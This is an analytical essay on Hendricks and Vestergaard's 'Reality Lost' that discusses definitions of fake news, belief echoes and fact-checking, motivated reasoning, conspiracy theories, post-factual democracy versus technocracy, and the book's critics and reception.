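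The intent behind a story can also change as it spreads. A satirist might write it, a teenager copy it for clicks, and a pensioner share it because she believes it. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) point out in *Information Disorder*, a Council of Europe report, that the creator, producer and distributor of a message may be different people. It therefore makes more sense to ask about the intent behind each act of publishing than to classify the story once and for all.

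*Defining Misinformation* quotes a definition by David Lazer and colleagues that partly avoids the problem. They describe fake news as fabricated information that resembles news "in form, but not in organisational process or intent". An outsider can check the process by looking for editors, named reporters and published corrections. But the definition excludes truthful undeclared advertisements, because they are not fabricated.

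Other researchers have given up the term. Wardle avoids it because it is too crude to cover the variety of misleading material, and because politicians use it to attack news organisations they dislike. Dutilh Novaes and de Ridder (2021), in *Is Fake News Old News?*, describe how the term's meaning reversed. In 2014 the journalist Craig Silverman applied it to a website that had invented an Ebola outbreak in Texas. A few years later, Trump and his supporters were using it for mainstream news they didn't like. Dutilh Novaes and de Ridder doubt that "fake news" refers to a single stable phenomenon. They study coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion and set the Macedonian sites aside as clickbait.

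Wardle's replacement classifies information by whether it is false and whether it is meant to harm. Misinformation is false but not meant to harm, disinformation is false and knowingly shared to cause harm, and "malinformation" is genuine but shared to cause harm. Malinformation covers a case that the book's scale handles badly. Two days before the French presidential run-off in 2017, hackers released nine gigabytes of material from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, which according to the campaign mixed real documents with forgeries. The real ones would count as verified facts in Zone 1. Wardle's categories, however, don't fit Boris well. He was not trying to hurt anyone, so his stories fall under misinformation, along with honest mistakes. "Feigned news" describes what he did better, and one can keep that idea without the label "fake news", which politicians have spoiled.

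### Belief echoes and fact checks

Emily Thorson's doctoral dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2014), explains that fact-checkers assume a successful correction stops a false claim from affecting people's attitudes. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) tested this assumption in three experiments. Negative political information continued to shape participants' attitudes after they stopped believing it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson called this a "belief echo" and found that it can arise automatically or through deliberate thought, such as when someone reasons that a politician who attracts such rumours has probably done something wrong. Thorson and Stohler (2018) likewise conclude that false information can affect political attitudes even after a successful correction.

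Hendricks and Vestergaard also argue that a fact check has to repeat the false claim, which strengthens the belief echo and may sometimes make matters worse. The existence of belief echoes does not show that corrections have this effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who never heard a rumour about a politician rate her at 60 out of 100, people who heard it rate her at 40, and people who heard it along with a correction rate her at 52. The echo is the remaining 8 points, but the correction still recovered 12 of the 20 points lost to the rumour.

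In this example, a fact check can do harm by telling people about a rumour they had not heard. If a share *h* of the audience already knows the rumour, and a late correction works as well as an immediate one, publishing the fact check changes the average rating by 12*h* − 8(1 − *h*). This is positive when *h* is above 0.4, so a fact-checker who cared only about the politician's reputation should correct widely known rumours but not obscure ones. Thorson raises a related ethical concern about publicly correcting false claims.

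*Misinformation and Its Correction*, a review chapter, describes two explanations for why misinformation survives correction: the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the false belief, and the "continued influence effect", in which people keep using the misinformation after hearing the correction. Backfire now looks like the smaller problem. Corrections usually make beliefs more accurate, but misperceptions can persist for years, especially when politicians and media keep repeating the claim and tie it to a group's identity. Many people also don't trust corrections. In a September 2016 survey cited in *Reality Lost*, only 29 percent of American voters trusted media fact checks.

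Repetition also makes a false story look better supported than it is, which Hendricks and Vestergaard call "information whitewashing". In January 2017 an obscure outlet, Donbass News Agency, reported that the United States was sending 3,600 tanks to Europe, about twenty times the real number. Within days the story had appeared in several countries, users had shared it 40,000 times, and Russia's official news agency had quoted it. Someone who found it in five places might think five newsrooms had confirmed it, when all five were repeating one report. Bots can add to the effect by making a story seem popular.

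### Motivated reasoning and loyal lies

Chapter 5 explains why people hold on to false beliefs. Information that contradicts our convictions causes an unpleasant tension called cognitive dissonance. We can avoid it by choosing agreeable sources, or by finding reasons to dismiss what we don't want to hear. In "motivated reasoning", people start from a conclusion and accept only the facts that support it. Hendricks and Vestergaard cite a study that found a correlation between belief in free markets and scepticism about climate science, and they see similar resistance on the left to evidence about gun laws.

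A correlation like this is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. People are often sensible to doubt a report that conflicts with everything else they believe, and people with different politics also trust different experts. A better example in the book is the finding that people do worse at mathematical problems when the correct answer goes against their politics. Differences in which experts people trust can't easily explain that, because the problem contains everything needed to answer it.

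The book also describes a 2000 study by James Kuklinski and colleagues of what people know about welfare benefits. Those with the strongest ideological opinions tended to be the most wrong and the most confident. Jerit and Zhao (2020), reviewing American research since then, also emphasise the motives that shape reasoning, and ask whether misinformation can be corrected at all. Researchers still disagree about how gullible people are in general. Dutilh Novaes and de Ridder think we are poor at detecting lies, but note that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier considers people quite good at judging what to believe.

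People sometimes repeat a falsehood without believing it. A "blue lie", named after police officers who lied to protect colleagues, is a lie told on behalf of a group. After Trump's inauguration, pollsters showed people photographs of his crowd and Obama's much larger one from 2009. Fifteen percent of Trump's supporters said that the picture of Trump's crowd showed more people. Hendricks and Vestergaard suggest that this answer may have been a loyal lie. If so, polls can exaggerate how many people are misinformed, and a fact check would do little for respondents who already knew the answer. Some of the 19 percent of Americans who said in 2015 that it was at least partly true that Obama was not a legitimate citizen may not have believed it either.

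### Populism and indignation

Loyal lies make sense to people who see politics as a fight between enemies, and populists encourage that view. Hendricks and Vestergaard treat populism as a strategy that the left or the right can use, and give Hugo Chávez as a left-wing example. They follow the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who holds that populists claim to be the only true representatives of the people. This claim lets populists cast opponents as traitors and dismiss journalists who report unwelcome facts as part of the hostile elite.

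The book has an unusual explanation of why this appeals to voters. For centuries, theologians told people who suffered that they had sinned, or that their suffering served a greater good. Hendricks and Vestergaard think economists and politicians now say much the same to people who lose their jobs: they should have got a better education, and globalisation benefits everyone in the long run. Populists instead tell them that somebody else is to blame, and promise to do something about it. The chapter has no data on whether voters think this way, but Hendricks and Vestergaard do take their grievances seriously, and grant that rising inequality may give them good reason to be angry.

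Anger also helps stories to spread. The book cites a 2012 study by Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman, which found that articles provoking anger, fear or awe were more likely to go viral, whereas sadness makes people less active. This helps to explain why falsehood might spread better than truth, which the economics of the *New York Sun* could not, because someone who invents a story can make it more infuriating than what actually happened. However, a true report of an injustice can spread for the same reason. One of the headlines in the study's anger category was about Wall Street bonuses.

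### How conspiracy theories resist evidence

Hendricks and Vestergaard regard conspiracy theories as a more extreme form of the same us-versus-them story, in which the enemy is also hidden. They acknowledge that some conspiracies, such as Watergate, are real, but they object to a way of thinking based on three principles, which they take from the political scientist Michael Barkun: nothing happens by accident, everything is connected, and nothing is as it seems. "Pizzagate", for instance, connected Hillary Clinton, modern art and handkerchiefs to child abuse in the cellar of a Washington pizzeria, although the pizzeria has no cellar.

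The third principle makes such a theory almost impossible to refute, because believers assume the conspirators planted any contrary evidence. Officials would deny a plot whether or not it existed, so their denial should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction, yet believers count it as confirmation.

Hendricks and Vestergaard's best argument against the grander conspiracy theories is that too many people would have to keep quiet. If each conspirator independently has a 0.1 percent chance of talking in any given year, the chance that *n* people keep a secret for *t* years is 0.999^(*nt*). Ten people would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping it for ten years, and a thousand people about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The 0.1 percent is arbitrary, but the comparison shows why we can believe in a small political cover-up but not in a climate hoax involving nearly all the world's climate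 scientists.

### One-sided news diets and polarisation

A filter bubble is an information diet that algorithms or a person's own choices have narrowed to agreeable content. It differs from a political bubble, which concerns how much coverage one item gets. A row about the burka could be a political bubble if it dominated every newspaper in Denmark, left and right, even if no one was in a filter bubble.

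Hendricks and Vestergaard warn that one-sided news diets distort people's picture of reality, but they emphasise choice and partisan television more than algorithms. They argue that cable channels such as Fox News and MSNBC have added to polarisation by selling each side the news it wants. In a study they cite, Republicans were more likely to choose a story labelled Fox News than one with no source or one from CNN or NPR. Democrats had the opposite preferences, though less strongly. This is good evidence that people prefer sources that share their politics, but it does not show how much those sources polarise them, since people who are already polarised would make the same choices.

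An experiment that changes what people see can separate the two. Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on polarisation. But advertisements are only one part of a feed, and six weeks is short compared with years of watching Fox News, so the result does not rule out a slower effect from the other news people see.

It is also easy to overestimate how much fake news people see. Wardle reports Silverman's finding that the 20 most successful false election stories drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook in the last three months of the 2016 campaign, while the top 20 from major news sites drew 7.4 million. But this comparison leaves out everything else the major sites published, and one user can account for many shares. Surveys are not much better at measuring exposure. In a Kenyan poll cited in the book,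 90 percent of respondents said they had seen or heard false reports around the 2017 election, but this does not show how often they did, and people who were fooled by a story would not have counted it. *Defining Misinformation* concludes from studies of what people encounter that misinformation is less common than other content, and that most of it is misleading rather than verifiably false. If so, most misinformation falls in Zone 2 of the book's scale, where fact-checkers have the least to refute.

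## Post-factual democracy and the book's reception

Most democracies have some fake news, some voters who resist facts and the occasional political bubble. In Chapter 6, Hendricks and Vestergaard describe what a democracy would look like if these problems took over. Such a post-factual democracy bases its debates, decisions and laws on "politically opportune but factually misleading narratives". These narratives may be plain lies, or they may consist of facts selected to fit a story.

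The definition in the Danish original is slightly stricter. It requires the narratives to replace facts as the basis of politics, according to the wording quoted in a review by Pedersen (2018), *Ud af ængsteligheden og ind i analysen* ("out of anxiety and into analysis"). The English wording is less clear about whether facts may still play a part.

The book's main example is the row over the weather and the size of the crowd at Trump's inauguration in 2017. During the row, his press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the White House could sometimes disagree with the facts. Hendricks and Vestergaard worry that in an extreme case even whether the sun is shining would depend on a person's party, and people would see scientists, judges and reporters as either friends or enemies.

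Hendricks and Vestergaard also quote a George W. Bush adviser who told the journalist Ron Suskind in 2002 that "we create our own reality". This example is less clear, because a government that starts a war does create new facts, which is different from denying existing ones.

### A scale with technocracy at the other end

Post-factual democracy is what the sociologist Max Weber called an "ideal type", a purified concept that helps us compare real cases, although no real case fits it completely. It lies at one end of a scale. At the other end is "factual democracy", a technocracy in which experts decide everything, including what a good society is, and citizens who object are considered simply wrong rather than of a different opinion. Francis Bacon imagined something like this in *The New Atlantis* (1627), about an island that has a king but is really controlled by a council of scientists.

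The book's modern example is the euro crisis. The European Union, and Germany in particular, pressed austerity on countries such as Italy and Greece as a technical necessity. Economists can estimate how much debt a country can bear, but they have no special authority on whether pensioners or companies should pay it off. Hendricks and Vestergaard think anger at such policies may be one cause of post-factual tendencies, including the hostility to experts in the Brexit campaign. They don't recommend a return to any earlier period, because politicians have always lied and the more "factual" politics of the recent past was not very democratic.

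Hendricks and Vestergaard's ideal is a division of labour in which scientists, courts and journalists establish the facts, while citizens and politicians debate whether those facts are fair and what to do about them. For example, statisticians would count how many refugees arrived last year, and citizens and politicians would debate how many the country should accept.

This ideal does not fit on the scale very well, because the division of labour can fail in two separate ways. Let *p* be the share of factual questions that politicians settle to suit themselves, and *e* the share of value questions that experts settle for everybody else. A completely post-factual democracy has *p* = 1 and *e* = 0, a pure technocracy has *p* = 0 and *e* = 1, and the ideal has both at 0. Halfway between the two extremes, however, both are ½. A country can also get worse in both respects at once, for instance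 if its government calls spending cuts a technical necessity and then lies about their effects.

### Can anyone separate facts from values?

Hendricks and Vestergaard concede that the division of labour is never complete, because scientists and journalists also have limited attention and must decide what is important when choosing what to investigate. They conclude that value-free science and journalism are impossible, but that objectivity is still worth aiming for.

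Hendricks and Vestergaard also accept that experts make mistakes. After the financial crisis, the economist Paul Krugman accused his own profession of mistaking mathematical beauty for truth. Such criticism from inside a field can improve it, whereas someone who rejects climate research because they distrust climate scientists gives those scientists nothing they can use to improve their work.

Pedersen asks what makes a piece of information a fact and who should verify it. The book's answer is reliable methods and the institutions that use them. This answer works for questions like the size of a crowd, but it gives no guidance when two respectable institutions disagree.

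Michael Hannon's *The Politics of Post-Truth* raises a deeper objection, using an example from the political theorist Maxime Lepoutre. Briana lives in a rural area where jobs are scarce and environmental rules would threaten them. Amy is a scientist who hasn't noticed this threat. Their values affect how much proof each of them needs, so Amy may be willing to assert that humans are changing the climate on less evidence than Briana has reason to demand.

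A simple calculation shows how far this objection applies. Suppose a claim has probability *q* of being true, acting on it does harm *A* if it is false, and ignoring it does harm *B* if it is true. Acting is the better choice when (1 − *q*)*A* is less than *qB*, or when *q* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If Briana thinks *A* is four times as large as *B*, she needs to be more than 80 percent sure. If Amy thinks *B* is four times as large as *A*, anything above 20 percent is enough for her. They can therefore agree that the evidence makes the claim 60 percent likely and still disagree about whether to act.

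The division of labour can still work despite this if scientists report *q* and leave *A* and *B* to voters. Hannon also accepts that caring about jobs has no effect on whether the climate is changing. The stronger the evidence, the less the disagreement matters. At 99 percent, Briana could reasonably refuse to act only if she thought *A* was more than 99 times as large as *B*. The objection is therefore more serious for uncertain questions, such as the effects of a lockdown early in a pandemic, than for well-established ones.

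### How distrust protects politicians

The book's main reason for fearing a post-factual democracy is that its voters could not hold politicians to account. A country is a democracy only if citizens can at least dismiss the people who govern them. Hendricks and Vestergaard argue that elections achieve this only under three conditions:

1. Facts about what politicians have done must reach the voters.
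2. Voters must have good reason to trust the media that report these facts, and must trust them enough.
3. Voters must act on the facts on election day.

Distrust can interfere with all three. People who think a newspaper lies are unlikely to read it, so its reports don't reach them. If they hear about a report anyway, they may dismiss it, especially when a politician they like has called the paper fake news. And if they think all politicians lie, they have no reason to abandon one who gets caught. Hendricks and Vestergaard sum up this attitude as "I prefer my liar to yours".

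These losses multiply. If 80 percent of voters hear about a scandal, 80 percent of those believe it, and 80 percent of the believers would change their vote because of it, only about half the electorate would vote differently. A politician who wants to escape punishment needs to make just one of these figures small.

Machiavelli advised a diplomat to use words to hide facts, but to make sure that nobody noticed and to have excuses ready in case they did. He assumed that getting caught would have bad consequences. Hendricks and Vestergaard fear that these consequences are disappearing, and they cite a 2016 Gallup poll in which 51 percent of Democrats but only 14 percent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media. With trust that low, a Republican politician would have had little to fear from a critical newspaper report, at least among Republicans.

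But the poll measures only how much people trust the media, while the book's condition also requires that they have good reason to. Readers who became more sceptical after the false reports about Iraqi weapons were responding sensibly to evidence. A country's score could also rise because people became more gullible, which would not improve accountability.

The re-election of a known liar is also weaker evidence of post-factual democracy than it seems. Because a single vote covers many issues, a voter may fully believe the reports of a scandal and still prefer the liar's policies on tax or abortion. That voter has weighed the facts, even if the result is unattractive.

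Democracies rely on checks on power as well as elections. Denmark has an ombudsman, an official who checks how the authorities apply the law, and the US Congress can remove a president. But such checks depend on politicians who put the law above their party. Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate only when it was clear that Republican senators would not save him. Politicians have less reason to put the law first if their own voters don't believe the charges.

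### Arendt and the step to tyranny

In May 2017 Trump sent his supporters an e-mail with the subject "Stop the FAKE NEWS". Hendricks and Vestergaard object that he was asking the public to hold the media to account, when the media are supposed to hold a president to account before the public. They think the e-mail's rhetoric begins to resemble totalitarian propaganda, because it also described his supporters as a movement fighting for America's survival.

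Hendricks and Vestergaard draw on Hannah Arendt's 1951 study of totalitarianism. Arendt argued that totalitarian propaganda offers lonely and alienated people a coherent story in which they have a part, and teaches them to suspect a secret purpose behind every public act. In her view, the ideal subject of such a regime was someone who no longer distinguished fact from fiction, rather than a convinced Nazi or Communist. Hendricks and Vestergaard infer that if people no longer trust any reliable source, a leader can decide what counts as real. They conclude that post-factuality "may be a prelude to tyranny".

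The caution is justified. Arendt describes the kind of people a totalitarian regime would like to have. A country with many such people will not necessarily get a totalitarian regime, because people who believe nobody may not believe the leader either.

The book's own idea of loyal lies also complicates the argument. If some of Trump's supporters chose the wrong photograph of the inauguration out of loyalty, they knew which crowd was bigger, so they were not Arendt's ideal subjects. They might still be useful to an authoritarian leader, who doesn't need people to be sincere as long as they say the right things in public. This would be a different route to tyranny from the one in Chapter 6, and fact-checking would do even less to prevent it.

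### Is talk of "post-truth" itself a danger?

"Post-truth" was Oxford Dictionaries' word of the year in 2016, and some scholars think the alarm about it has itself done harm. In *Post-Truth Discourses and Their Limits*, Farkas and Schou (2020) analysed more than 125 academic publications and 350 other texts, mostly journalism, from 2015 to 2018. They studied how people who believed there was a crisis of truth understood democracy, without trying to establish whether the crisis existed. They found that many of these people treated democracy as a system for reaching rational agreement based on facts.

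They think this leaves out half of liberal democracy. They follow the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who describes it as a compromise between liberalism, which protects individual rights, and popular sovereignty, or rule by the people. Mouffe argues that technocratic government has weakened popular sovereignty since the 1980s and that populism is a response. If so, giving experts more power in order to defend truth could worsen the resentment that populists draw on.

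In NTNU's *The way fake news is addressed might be more dangerous*, a summary of their own book, Farkas and Schou warn that governments have turned to censorship in the name of truth. They accept that disinformation is a real problem, but want to address it by bringing decisions closer to citizens and limiting corporate influence on politics.

These critics are addressing the wider debate, and much of their criticism does not apply to "Reality Lost". Hendricks and Vestergaard also reject technocracy, trace some populist anger to it, and look for remedies that do not restrict free speech. They warn against blaming everything on foreign villains, too. *News on fake news*, a study of 288 Danish articles from the two national elections of 2019, found similar blame in the press, which presented fake news as an outside threat to national security.

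Farkas and Schou disagree with Hendricks and Vestergaard mainly about facts. They call deciding what counts as true "a deeply political activity", even in science, while Hendricks and Vestergaard hold that whether something is a fact is not a political question. Farkas and Schou have a point about figures such as the poverty rate, since somebody has to decide who counts as poor, but their view is much less convincing about the number of tanks the United States sent to Europe.

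Hannon, who does not mention Hendricks and Vestergaard either, attacks the idea that people have stopped caring about truth. Even people who think the Earth is flat believe their view is true. Most voters sincerely hold their political opinions and are puzzled that others disagree. Hannon suggests that voters go wrong because society is complicated or because they trust unreliable sources, and that people who call this "post-truth" turn a problem of knowledge into an accusation about motives. People, usually on the left, can then use the label to dismiss their opponents without listening to them. Hannon thinks this increases hostility between the parties, but the article has no data on this.

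This criticism fits the book better. Hendricks and Vestergaard define post-factual democracy by which narratives guide politics, so the term could apply to a country where everyone is sincere. But they also write that respect for reality has disappeared in such a democracy, and their chapter on motivated reasoning explains error largely by what people want to believe. Their examples are less one-sided than Hannon's argument would suggest. They describe left-wing Americans who saw Russia behind everything after 2016, even the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri.

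The accountability argument is a criticism of politicians who lie and then attack whoever finds out, so it doesn't depend on contempt for voters. Hannon discusses a similar worry of the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who prefers the term "post-shame" because public figures seem less embarrassed when someone exposes their lies.

### No way to measure the movement

Reality Lost treats post-factual democracy as an ideal type, so it doesn't have to say which countries are post-factual. We can compare countries with an ideal type without setting a threshold, but we need some way to measure how close each one is to it. Hendricks and Vestergaard don't provide one, even though their book is about how a democracy "devolves". Pedersen noticed this problem in the Danish version, which presents the post-factual state as an ideal type and also warns that we are well on the way there.

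Denying a golden age makes the warning harder to support. Pedersen points out that people have long twisted the facts about smoking and vaccines for political purposes. If politics has always been like this, we need to show that it is getting worse, and a collection of striking cases from 2016 and 2017 can't show that.

Parts of the scale look measurable. Researchers could take a random sample of laws from each decade and check how often the sponsors' main factual claims contradicted the official statistics of the time. They could also track how many votes politicians lose after a newspaper proves that they lied. Neither measure would cover the whole scale, and the two might move in opposite directions, but they would at least make the warning testable.

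### Reviews, translations and later work

The book seems to have had few reviews, and those discuss the Danish edition. Pedersen, then a doctoral student at Aarhus University, reviewed it in the Danish journal *Politik* and was mostly unimpressed. Pedersen complains that the book jumps between Denmark and the United States without enough context, and that Hendricks and Vestergaard never explain how they chose their cases, even though they condemn cherry-picking. Pedersen also thinks they overlook what is good about the new media. Black Lives Matter and #MeToo used digital platforms to bring neglected experiences into public debate, which the editors who once decided what the public could read had not always done.

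This last point matters for the accountability argument because a movement that exposes abuse by powerful people gives the public facts that established media had missed. Platforms that spread rumours can therefore also help to meet the book's first condition.

The other review, *Praise and circus while democracy dies* in the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid, is friendlier. Niels Johan Juhl-Nielsen values the book's framework for understanding fake news but regrets that it gives no clue about how to reverse the trend.

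The book has at least two further translations. The German edition, *Postfaktisch*, came out in 2018 with a subtitle that means "the new reality in times of bullshit, fake news and conspiracy theories", according to Goodreads. Milan Perić translated the English version into Serbian as *Izgubljena stvarnost* (2024). The book's open licence lets anyone translate it without asking permission, which may have helped these editions appear.

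The English edition appears in open access catalogues and in the library of a European media freedom centre, but these listings are weak evidence of its influence. Altmetric's page on Chapter 1 shows 24 readers on Mendeley, a program for organising research papers, seven of them master's students. The total of 24 is small, but it excludes people who downloaded the free file without saving it to Mendeley.

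Hendricks and Vestergaard wrote two more short chapters on fake news for a 2019 Danish collection on social media. Hendricks then developed the argument about attention with the digital media expert Camilla Mehlsen. Their *The Ministry of Truth* (2022) examines the power of large technology companies over the information market. In *The Attention Economy with Vincent F. Hendricks and Camilla Mehlsen*, an interview on the Reimagining the Internet podcast, they explain that platforms have turned attention from a mental resource into a capital asset that yields data to sell to advertisers.

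Hendricks adds that this market, unlike an efficient one, does not weed out bad information, and that public debate now takes place on private property. He contrasts this with Denmark's roads, which the state owns so that everyone has equal access.

The interview also partly answers Ny Tid's complaint. Hendricks welcomes the European Union's Digital Services Act, which bans targeted advertising to minors, and suggests adding "friction", such as a limit on how long people can scroll. He compares this to putting clocks and windows in a casino. These proposals would reduce the time and data that platforms can take from users, but they do not directly address the distrust that worried him and Vestergaard in Chapter 6, because people who spend less time online can still read there that every newspaper lies.
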